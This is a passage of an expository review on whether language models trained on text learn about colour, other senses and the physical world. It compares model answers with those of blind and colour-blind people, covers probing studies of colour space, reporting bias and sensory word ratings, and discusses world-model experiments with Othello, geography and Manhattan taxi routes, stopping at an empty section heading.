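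The participants also explained their guesses. A sighted person said manuals are usually not too colourful "from my experience". A blind person reasoned that a manual would need a single colour to be easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4's explanation began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen a manual. Sighted people often write this phrase, and the model reproduced it along with a sensible guess. Blind people also hear such phrases all their lives, but the blind participant gave a reason that didn't depend on sight.

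Hauptman and colleagues think that blind people work out an object's colours from what its maker intended it to do. They leave open whether GPT-4 does something similar or draws on its memory of a vast amount of text. GPT-4 may also not have learned from text alone. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version as trained exclusively on text, whereas Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, call GPT-4 a multimodal model, meaning one that also handles images. If images were part of its training, its answers are weaker evidence of what can be learned from text.

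### Colours for numbers and invented words

Bananas and manuals have real colours, which somebody may have written down. In *Statistical or Embodied?*, Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) asked questions that text is less help in answering, such as the colour of "gricker". They recruited men because colour blindness is more common among them. More than 500 had full colour vision and more than 150 were colour-blind. Each participant picked the colours that matched a word most and least closely from a list of a dozen. The researchers also put each question to GPT-3.5 more than 100 times.

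Some of the words were easy, because any model that has read enough will connect "grass" with green and "blood" with red. Most, such as "shame", "sociology" and the numbers from one to five (written both as words and as digits), had no standard colour. The hardest were invented words such as "ambous" and "smeex". Even these can contain a hint. Guilbeault told AIhub in *Statistical or embodied?* (2026) that "glicker" suggests light because it resembles "glint" and "glimmer".

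Stanford University reported that, for each term, between 20% and 40% of people chose the same colour, compared with about 8% if they had picked at random. The most common colour for "math" was blue. GPT-3.5 also gave consistent answers, and it linked "math" with blue even more strongly than people did. For "gricker", though, people most often chose grey, while the model overwhelmingly chose green. Across all the words, the colour-blind and colour-seeing men resembled each other more than either group resembled the model.

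It is hard to say that the model got "gricker" wrong, since the word has no colour and both answers share its first two letters. The test measures whether a model answers as people do. In a harder task, the researchers asked for the colour least like "math". People most often said pink, and GPT-3.5 said purple. Guilbeault called such answers from the model "often nonsensical", but pink isn't opposite blue on a colour wheel either. *Statistical or Embodied?* also reports that the model often failed to give coherent answers about its own associations. This is a better reason to doubt the model, because it doesn't depend on treating the majority of people as correct.

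The last task used metaphors, and the researchers added a group of painters for it. Everyone interpreted familiar phrases, such as "they were on red alert", and new ones. GPT-3.5 could handle "it was a very pink party", explaining that people associate pink with happiness, love and kindness. It had more trouble with "the meeting made him burgundy", according to *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?* (McNulty, 2025). Painters did best on the new metaphors and were the most likely to explain them through the experience of colour. Having seen colours can't explain their advantage, because most of the other participants had seen them too. Years of mixing paint may have helped, or people who already think a lot about colour may be more likely to become painters.

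The researchers' institutions drew nearly opposite lessons from the similarity between colour-blind and colour-seeing men. McNulty, writing for the University of Southern California, took it to suggest that understanding a colour metaphor doesn't necessarily require visual perception. The researchers gave much the same interpretation in their summary for the Cognitive Science Society, *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*. Stanford University took the similarity, together with the model's difference from both groups, to suggest that even a limited experience of colour is key.

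Nearly all colour-blind men see some colours, so they can't settle the matter. The most common form, red-green colour blindness, affects about 8% of men of European origin, who probably see the world in blues and yellows, as *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* explains. A man with this condition can see that the sea is blue, so we learn little about someone in Mary's position when he also picks blue for "math".

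GPT-3.5 was also more than two years old when the study came out in July 2025, having powered ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022. Mukherjee and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 71 colours and a range of concrete and abstract concepts, and found that its ratings correlated strongly with people's. The two studies used different tasks, and GPT-4 is a larger model that may have learned from images, so the improvement doesn't show how well a model can do from text alone. But it is a reason not to treat GPT-3.5's answers as the limit for language models.

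### Bodies, other senses and conversation

Blind people have never seen blue, yet they have learned a good deal about it through language. Some writers treat them as proof of what a text-trained model could know, but Harnad pointed out that blind people understand what they are told with the help of touch, hearing and movement. Guilbeault made a similar point to AIhub about colour-blind people, who have emotions and a rich experience of sound. Like most people, they will match a made-up word such as "kiki" to a spiky shape and "bobo" to a round one, and they can use the same sense of likeness to choose a colour for "smeex".

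Blind people also learn from conversation. A blind child who hears that fire engines are red can ask why, and somebody who knows her can answer in terms she understands. Pretraining doesn't allow this kind of exchange, because the model's output has no effect on what text it gets next.

The model also has an advantage over blind people, because it has read far more than any person could. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as the colour of axolotls, while half of the blind adults in the earlier study didn't give yellow for bananas. Smaller models may answer "green" for a banana because of reporting bias, a mistake that blind people don't seem to make.

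Blind people's success shows that people can understand a great deal about colour without sight, but not that text alone is enough. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that text may teach a great deal, since any sufficiently powerful learner, biological or artificial, can recover much of the structure behind human thought from language. Testing this claim requires evidence from models themselves.

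Comparing models with people born blind is more useful when a model fails at something those people can do. Lack of sight isn't enough to explain such a failure, so researchers have to look at the other senses, conversation or the way the model learns. Nadler and colleagues' questions would make a good test if researchers put them to people blind from birth. If those people could name a colour for "math" and then a coherent opposite, GPT-3.5's trouble with opposites would need another explanation besides never having seen a colour.

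## How much of the sensory world can be learned from text

People born blind learn a great deal about colour from language, but they also have touch, hearing and other people to ask. A model trained only on text has none of these, so anything it has learned about how things look or taste must have come from writing. Some researchers examine the internal representations of such models to see whether words for sensations are related to each other in the same way as the sensations. Others ask the models the same questions that psychologists ask people.

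### Distances between colour words

Orange looks more like red than like blue. In CIELAB, a standard colour space, the more different two colours look, the further apart they lie. Each colour has three coordinates: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether colour words have a similar arrangement inside three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These older models learned by filling gaps in sentences or spotting replaced words, not by predicting the next word. The test had four steps:

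1. The researchers gave each colour word a place in the colour space. In an earlier survey, 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples, so the place of "blue" was the average position of the samples that people called blue. They kept the 18 most common words.
2. They gave each word a place in the model. They put all the words into the same set of sentences, such as "the skirt is blue" and "I have a blue skirt", and averaged the embeddings.
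3. They calculated how similar the two words in each of the 153 possible pairs were, once in the model and once in the colour space. In the model, the similarity was the correlation between the two embeddings. In the colour space it was exp(−0.001 × d²), where d is the distance between the colours. This gives 0.90 for a distance of 10, 0.08 for 50 and almost nothing for 100, because beyond a certain distance two colours simply look different.
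4. They compared the two sets of similarities with Kendall's τ, which measures how often they agree about which of two pairs is more alike. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time.

The best layer of BERT reached a τ of 0.24, meaning agreement in about 62% of comparisons. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours among the words, the agreement was no better than chance. So the models had learned something from text about how colours look, but not much. FastText, a simpler method that gives each word a single fixed embedding, reached 0.23. Much of this structure therefore seems to come from the words that colour words tend to appear with.

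Abdou and colleagues also trained a formula to predict a sample's coordinates from the embeddings of the words people had used for it. With BERT and ELECTRA, the formula explained over 75% of the variation in the coordinates, even after the researchers subtracted its score on shuffled colours. But people had described all 330 samples with mixtures of the same few words, so the formula could have learned a separate position for each word even if the embeddings had been random. A much simpler measure, how much more often each word appears near a colour word than chance would predict, scored 70% to 72%. The comparison of distances is better evidence because it involves no training on the colours.

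The agreement also varied by colour. Warm colours such as red and orange fitted the colour space better than cool ones, and words that often occur in set phrases, such as "white" in "white lie", tended to fit less well.

### Rotten meat red

Single words such as "red" are easier to learn from text than more subjective colour names. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023) collected 953,522 colours from a website where users make up the names, such as "red pine brown" and "mysterious skyscape". The agreement between the embeddings of the names and the colours was low overall, and it fell further as the names became more subjective. Since people often describe colours in subjective and abstract ways, Loyola and colleagues suggested that a model may need perceptual grounding to handle ordinary colour language.

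The names would be hard for anyone, though. A person who heard only "mysterious skyscape" might imagine dark blue, purple or orange. Without human scores to compare with, it is hard to say how much of the models' difficulty comes from never having seen a sky.

The models did much better at comparing two colours. After a few examples, a model had to complete a sentence such as "rotten meat red is … than ripe red pepper" from a list of 81 comparatives, including "darker" and "lighter". The right word usually ranked near the top, and subjective colour names made little difference to its ranking. So a model can often get a comparison right without a consistent map of all the colours. It may not need much knowledge of colour either, since "rotten" already suggests something darker than "ripe".

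### Newer models

The models in these studies are small and old by the standards of 2026. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) examined newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the middle layers, colours formed a ring much like the colour wheel, but the ring broke up in layers closer to the output.

However, the prompts contained codes instead of colour words. In a code such as #9B081A, the digits give the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen. The models could evidently decode them, since their descriptions of this colour included "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue". A model can tell from these numbers alone that two colours are similar, so the ring is weak evidence about what models learn from ordinary sentences. The same problem affects the results for musical pitch, because the prompts gave each tone's frequency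 in hertz.

Taste was a fairer test, because the prompts only named substances such as quinine. The models recovered the overall layout of tastes but were less reliable about particular pairs. Singh and Chopra warn that a layout like the human one is not evidence of human-like perception.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, studied verbal descriptions of colours in several languages. The models' arrangement of colours matched CIELAB, a colour space based on human vision, with a score between 0 and 0.2 (1 is a perfect match). The arrangements for two different languages in the same model matched each other better, with scores between 0.15 and 0.7. The researchers concluded that models learn more about how people talk about colour, which is partly the same across languages, than about how colours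 look.

In this study too, the match with the colour space was best in the early and middle layers and fell sharply towards the output. The model may still have the information at that point, because the last layers prepare the next word, and after "dark green" the next word is more likely to be "jacket" than another colour. A model can also know a good deal about colour even when the overall match is weak. At the layers where the match was best, simple classifiers trained on the embeddings identified colours with 96.7% accuracy.

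### Why text has so many green bananas

Writers rarely mention that bananas are yellow, which is an example of reporting bias. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. A model that copied these frequencies would get the usual colour of bananas wrong.

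To measure the problem, Paik and colleagues asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 basic colours. The resulting Color Dataset includes 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 115 that can be almost any colour, such as cars. Writers have less reason to mention a colour that readers already expect. In the digitised books, they put a colour directly before the object in only 5.6% of mentions of the first group, compared with 20.3% for the second.

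The researchers then tested GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and found that the models' answers matched the colour frequencies in text more closely than they matched people's judgments. For objects with one typical colour, the best model chose the right colour 43% of the time. Picking the colour that appeared most often before the object's name in the books would have been right 44% of the time.

*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The table gives the results when the prompt included five worked examples. Accuracy is for the objects with one typical colour, and the correlations are for all 521 objects.

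| Model | Parameters | Correlation with text | Correlation with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about 350 million | 0.42 | 0.25 | 20% |
| GPT-3 | about 1.3 billion | 0.52 | 0.37 | 32% |
| GPT-3 | about 6.7 billion | 0.57 | 0.47 | 54% |
| GPT-3 | about 175 billion | 0.56 | 0.62 | 82% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 0.62 | 0.53 | 53% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 0.61 | 0.62 | 73% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 0.60 | 0.66 | 81% |

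As GPT-3 grew, its answers at first moved closer to both the text and people's judgments. Beyond a certain size, they kept moving closer only to people's judgments. The largest versions of both models agreed more with people's judgments than with the text.

This is possible because a model predicts from the whole passage, not just from the word "banana". The prompt began "It is known that most bananas have the color", and somebody who writes that will probably continue with "yellow". Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how words such as "most" change what comes next, or may have memorised longer passages that state the usual colour. In both cases the information was in the text, but reporting bias had made it rare, and the smaller models did not learn it.

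These early results cover a single property and models that are several generations old. They show that reporting bias in text doesn't have to produce the same bias in a model's answers, but not how well larger models do with other facts that people rarely write down.

### Rating words by sense

Colour may be easier to learn from text than other sensations because languages have so many words for it. To study other sensations too, researchers can use the Lancaster Norms, for which 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words. They rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly they experience what each word stands for through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, the feeling of what is happening inside the body, such as hunger.

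In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini these questions about 4,442 words. They added seven questions from another collection, the Glasgow Norms, that don't ask about a particular sense or action, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. The models at first replied that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing.

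People don't agree perfectly about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared how well a model agreed with a person to how well two people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no reliable evidence that the model agreed less well.

| Kind of question | Questions × models | Model matched people as well as they match each other |
|---|---|---|
| Not about a particular sense or action | 7 × 4 = 28 | 16 |
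| Senses | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 |
| Actions | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 |

The drop is steep, but GPT-4 had all six successes on senses and actions, while the other three models fell short on every question about them. For vision, touch and actions of the hand and arm, GPT-4 agreed with individual people better than they agreed with one another. This may be because a model trained on many people's writing gives something like an average answer, without the quirks of any one person.

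Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the especially poor results on actions. People may write less about how their bodies move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The first would be another case of reporting bias, which a larger model might overcome, as the largest models did with bananas.

### Did pictures make the difference?

According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images and text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM on text alone. If the images helped, GPT-4 should improve on GPT-3.5 most on the questions most closely related to vision. The researchers measured how closely each question relates to vision by correlating people's ratings. Words that people find easy to picture also tend to get high ratings for vision (a correlation of 0.69), whereas ratings for taste and vision have almost no correlation (0.01).

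The improvement followed this pattern. A question's relation to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and for 26% from PaLM to Gemini. If GPT-4 were simply better at everything, we would expect a more even improvement.

However, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in ways besides image training that OpenAI hasn't fully disclosed, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images. Making a text-only model larger may also improve its answers to sensory questions more than its other answers. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. On the sensory scales, the correlation between people's ratings and those of Llama 3.1, a text-only model, was −0.16 for the version with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 for the one with 70 billion. On the scales for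 emotions and other internal matters, it rose only from 0.74 to 0.75.

Chlapanis and colleagues also compared two sizes of Qwen3 with versions that take images. The text-only version agreed better with people at both sizes, by 0.70 to 0.52 for the larger one. The versions may also differ in their training data and post-training, so this doesn't prove that images do harm. But Xu and colleagues themselves found that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. Training on images may have helped GPT-4, but it doesn't seem necessary to reach that level.

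Xu and colleagues collected the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in mid-2023, so their results are older than their publication date suggests. Among the models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested in 2026, Gemini 3 Flash reached a correlation of 0.89 on the sensory scales and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.87. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they are based on different words and on the average ratings of a group of people. Still, they make it hard to argue that language models in general can't identify which things people see, hear or taste.

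Movement remained a weakness. On the one scale about motion, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.58, while two groups of people would agree at 0.75 or better on every scale. The lack of a body can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model that also has no body, scored 0.69.

### What comes to mind

In all these tests, the question names the sense. Chlapanis and colleagues also gave their 21 models an open task that psychologists had earlier given to people. For each of 293 abstract nouns, a model had to list four things that came to mind. The example in the prompt was "sympathy", with the answers "hug, friends, joy, sun".

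Another model then sorted the answers into four categories. In the example, a hug is sensory, friends are social, joy is an internal state, and the sun is only a verbal association. This gave each noun a profile, such as half sensory and half social, which the researchers compared with the profile from people's answers.

On the listing task, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an average correlation of 0.38 with people, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models did far better on the rating task, where the best score was 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.87. The choice of nouns doesn't explain the difference, because on the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

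The models' answers differed most from people's in how rarely they mentioned feelings, although the paper's title suggests that the models lack contact with the physical world. About 33% of people's answers concerned emotions and other internal states, compared with 14% of GPT-5.4's. Verbal associations made up 26% of people's answers and 45% of GPT-5.4's. The models gave sensory answers about as often as people did, though often for different nouns.

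The ceiling of 0.97 may be slightly too high. The original nouns were German, and the models worked with English translations, so a group of English speakers might not have reached 0.97 either. But a second experiment, based on a study with English words, gave almost the same result, with a best score of 0.37 against a ceiling of 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues consider the gap specific to abstract words, but even for concrete words in the second experiment, the best model reached only 0.53 against the same ceiling.

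Some of the difference between models and people probably comes from post-training. Two small base models were closer to people than the assistants made from them when given the same prompt, at 0.45 against 0.36 for Qwen3 8B and 0.41 against 0.37 for Gemma 3 4B. Lacking a body or a childhood can't explain this gap, because neither version had them. The comparison is rough, because base models need several examples before they will do the task, and the examples can influence the answers.

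When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to recall times it had personally encountered the thing, its score fell from 0.30 to 0.24.

So a model can contain information about the senses and emotions without using it as people do. An answer that leaves out such information doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

### Getting the information out

If text doesn't contain the sensory information, practice with the rating scale shouldn't enable a model to provide it. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. They used the ratings to calculate how similar each word is to every other, then compared the model's similarities with people's. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 with training.

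Before this training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for vision correlated at −0.08 with people's, even though the model can take images. A model can therefore fail such a test for reasons other than a lack of visual input.

The effect also carried over to other languages and other questions. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words from 0.19 to 0.58. It also raised the score for actions from 0.11 to 0.35, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

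The 2,358 word ratings used in training contain nothing about how strongly people smell or touch the things named by the 1,572 other words, so the model must already have had useful information about those words. Training taught it to turn that information into ratings. It may have learned fairly simple rules, such as that people can usually see whatever they can hold. Wu and colleagues also trained a version on multiple-choice questions about perception, but it did no better than the original model on five of the 11 rating scales. Training on ratings seems to have improved the model's answers to one kind of question, and may not have given it a broader grasp of the senses.

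Even much simpler systems contain some of this information. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small network to predict the Lancaster ratings from word embeddings, including older kinds based only on which words occur together. With ratings scaled so that 5 becomes 1, the average squared error on words outside the training set was about 0.016. This was more than 40% lower than the error of 0.028 from guessing the average rating for every word.

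Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, did something similar for Mandarin. They collected new ratings from native speakers and predicted them from text with simple regression. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.62. On average, the new ratings correlated almost exactly as well with those from an earlier study, in which other Chinese speakers had answered the same 11 questions about 664 nouns.

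Gupta and colleagues found their smallest errors for taste and smell, while Chen and colleagues found weaker correlations for these senses than for vision and hearing. Both results can be true because most words describe things with almost no taste or smell. If 95 out of 100 words have a taste rating of zero, guessing zero every time produces a small average error but doesn't help to find the other five. In the Chinese ratings, the average was 0.5 out of 5 for taste and 2.7 for vision. Wu and colleagues also found the least improvement in taste and smell, which they attributed to the narrow range of the ratings. The weak correlations may therefore be due more to the ratings than to any difficulty in describing smells in writing.

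Embeddings can also predict some of the sensory associations people have with invented words. Gupta and colleagues generated such words, predicted their ratings and asked 281 students which ones suggested a particular sense or body part. The students' choices matched the predictions reasonably well for hearing and for feelings inside the body, with correlations of about 0.7, but there was no reliable match for touch or smell. One of the hearing words was "crilollering". The students had never seen it before, so any associations they had with it must have come from its form, as with the colour of "gricker".

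### What a rating measures

A rating records how strongly people connect a word with a sense, not what the sensation is like. Honey and vinegar could both score 5 for taste, so a model could give both the right score without being able to tell sweet from sour. Similarity tests, such as those for colour, come closer to measuring the quality of a sensation because they involve judging which sensations are alike.

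High agreement may also come from memorisation. The Lancaster and Glasgow Norms have been public since 2019, so some models may have been trained on them. Xu and colleagues checked their results against other collections of ratings, but those were public too. Memorised ratings would make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, but they can't explain the low scores. Memorisation is also less of a worry for the new Chinese ratings, because Chen and colleagues predicted them with a method that had no access to the answers for the test words.

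Low agreement with people's answers doesn't always mean that a model is wrong about a fact. The Color Dataset covers objects that people can look at, so a model that gives green as the usual colour of carrots is wrong. But when people rate how strongly they experience justice through actions of the torso, the only check on an answer is what other people say. A model that gives an unusual rating differs from people, but it hasn't made a mistake about the physical world. Poor scores on such ratings therefore can't explain why models get facts wrong or why they are overconfident about them.

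It is also unclear how much of people's own ratings comes from their senses. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the work of Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language, and whether researchers can separate the two at all. Someone who has never smelled a truffle may give "truffle" a high rating for smell because she has read that pigs find truffles by smell. If a model gives the same rating, both ratings come from text.

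People who have been unable to smell since birth would make a useful comparison. They have heard others describe the smells of things like roses and drains all their lives, so they could probably rate how strongly other people experience each one by smell. If their ratings matched everyone else's, a model's success on the same questions would be little evidence that it had captured anything that can only be learned by smelling.

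## Correlations between words and models of the world

To predict the next word, a language model might memorise a long list of correlations. It might also build an internal representation of whatever the text describes, which would help it predict the text. People who doubt that language models know anything about the world often say that they learn "only statistical correlations". This is a fair description of the pretraining data, but it doesn't establish what the network computes.

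### When prediction needs a map

Suppose a network learns from ships' logs. Each log lists 20 moves of one mile north, south, east or west, and ends with the ship's position relative to the harbour. The network could learn to predict that position by memorising where every route ends. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, such routes, but they end at only 441 different positions. A network that keeps two running totals, one for north–south and one for east–west, can get the answer right for every route, including routes it wasn't trained on. A network with too few parameters to memorise the routes can lower its loss by learning to keep these totals. The totals would correspond to the ship's position, although the network had learned them from correlations between words.

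Now suppose the logs contain only the moves. A ship on the open sea can always go in any direction, so the network can predict a possible next move without tracking the ship's position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Good predictions alone are therefore weak evidence about what is inside a model.

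### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that researchers can test. They divide the network's computation into two parts. The first turns the input into internal activity, and the second turns that activity into output. The activity contains a world model if a simple function can read some simplified state of the world from it. In symbols, this requires two simple functions, φ and g, such that

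g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state w of the world. In the example of the ship, w is the actual voyage, α is the writing of the log, and f₁ is the first part of the network's computation. The function φ picks out the ship's position from the voyage, and g reads a position from the network's activity. The equation requires the two positions to agree, at least approximately.

The function g has to be simple, such as a weighted sum. A complicated function could compute the position from the log by itself, so we would learn nothing about the network from its success.

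Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can get the same state directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none can get it from the output. The ship's position is neither, because anyone can calculate it by counting the moves in the log, and the network's task was to output it. A world model is "causal" if it affects the network's output. If researchers change the activity so that g gives a different position, the output should change to match.

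### Reading the board and changing it

The best-known test used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc's colour can therefore depend on much of the game so far, and can't be worked out simply by counting moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or D6. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, and the 60 possible moves started out as unrelated symbols. After training, its first choice of move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before. Memorisation can't explain this result, because when the researchers chose one of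 the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then looked for the board with a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict some property from a network's internal activity. This probe predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, it misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with at least 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

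This probe was slightly more complicated than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum. A linear probe's error never fell below 20%, so the network seemed to have no simple representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that it did have one. The first linear probe had failed because it was trained to classify discs as black or white. A linear probe works well when it is trained to classify them by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

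A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network might not use it. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) therefore treats a readout that the tester supplies as part of the measuring instrument rather than part of the system.

An intervention can show whether the network uses the information. Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe gave a different state for one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the change. The method worked equally well for boards that cannot occur in a legal game, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Those boards were not in the network's training data, so it must have computed the legal moves from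 its representation of the board.

According to Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later studies found that the network also relies on a variety of brittle rules of thumb, so its model of the board doesn't explain everything it does.

### Places and dates

The Othello network learned only about a small world with exact rules. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the real world in Llama 2, a family of language models. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places, such as "Caspian Sea", and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activity. In the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, the probe explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it hadn't trained on. The share was 86% for places in the United States, but only 36% for places within New York City, most of which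 are obscure. A similar probe explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died.

However, the model might have stored only which country each place is in, and the probe might have learned where the countries are. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Within New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error to 0.43, which is close to random. Gurnee and Tegmark considered these results only weak evidence that the model itself had arranged the places on a map.

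They also fixed the value of a single neuron in the smallest version of Llama 2 while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book was written. Changing the value could change the predicted decade in all three cases, so the neuron affected the answer.

It is also unclear how much of the map came from the network's training. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that counts of which words occur together already contain rough information about geography, so nobody had yet shown that the map met their condition for being learned. *Language, Environment, and Robotic Navigation* (2024) describes how researchers reconstructed a map of Middle-earth from word patterns in *The Lord of the Rings*, so something described as "only correlations" may still contain a map. But Middle-earth is fictional. A map recovered from text shows what the text describes, and checking whether the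 place exists requires something other than the text.

### Directions in a rotated world

Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a language model could apply direction words to a layout it had never seen. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the experiment, the researchers drew small grids out of text characters, with one special character marking a position. The prompt paired some grids with words such as "north" or "left". The model then had to describe new grids, including some that called for direction words not in the examples. GPT-3 could do this but smaller models could not, and the mistakes GPT-3 made tended to be understandable.

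GPT-3 also succeeded when the researchers rotated the whole world, so that "north" might point to the right but east was still a quarter turn clockwise from north. It failed when they scrambled the directions, so that they no longer had their normal relations to one another. We would expect this if the model had learned from text how the directions are arranged and needed only a few examples to tell how the world was rotated.

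The result supports the idea that a language model can infer many of the connections between words and things from the structure of language if it is given a few of them. However, the "world" in this experiment was also text. GPT-3 connected words with patterns of characters, and it would have needed some other input to find north on an actual ship.

### A taxi driver's map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues, who devised the Connect 4 example, also tested networks on a real map. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained networks on taxi journeys written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. Both chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. On journeys it hadn't trained on, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

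The researchers then reconstructed a street map from journeys that the random-walk network had generated. The map contained streets in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. As a check, they added errors to correct journeys at the same rate as the network made them, and the map from these journeys was much closer to the real one. They also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. The table shows how often the complete journey was still valid.

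| Turns replaced at random | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map. They found similar problems in language models that solved puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 answered every puzzle correctly when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 often gave different answers for each set about which further clues would be consistent. It scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test.

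Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion about it. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could use this activity to detect the taxi there with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the activity so that the taxi seemed to be at another intersection, one move from its destination. In 200 such cases, the network chose the right move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers inserted a random intersection.

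Although the network's map was good, Beckmann and colleagues found that the network sometimes lost track of where the taxi was, which would explain the odd streets. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long journey with the destination still far away, a situation that is very rare in the training data, the pattern for the true position can become too weak. The pattern for a different intersection may then take over, and the network chooses a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern throughout, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

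This result doesn't hold for the network that had learned from shortest routes, where only 12.7% of the intersections passed the same test. For a larger network that learned from slightly varied shortest routes, the figure was just 17.1%, even though that network was the same size as the random-walk network. So a network can be excellent at finding routes with a poor map, and even an excellent map doesn't prevent every mistake.

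The training data seem to explain most of the difference. Random walks include streets that sensible drivers would avoid, so a network trained on them has to learn what lies there. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed when they forced it into unusual moves, while one trained on random games handled them almost perfectly. Reporting bias probably makes human writing more like championship games than random ones. If so, a language model's picture of the world may be least reliable on subjects people have had little reason to write about.

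### Predicting planets without gravity

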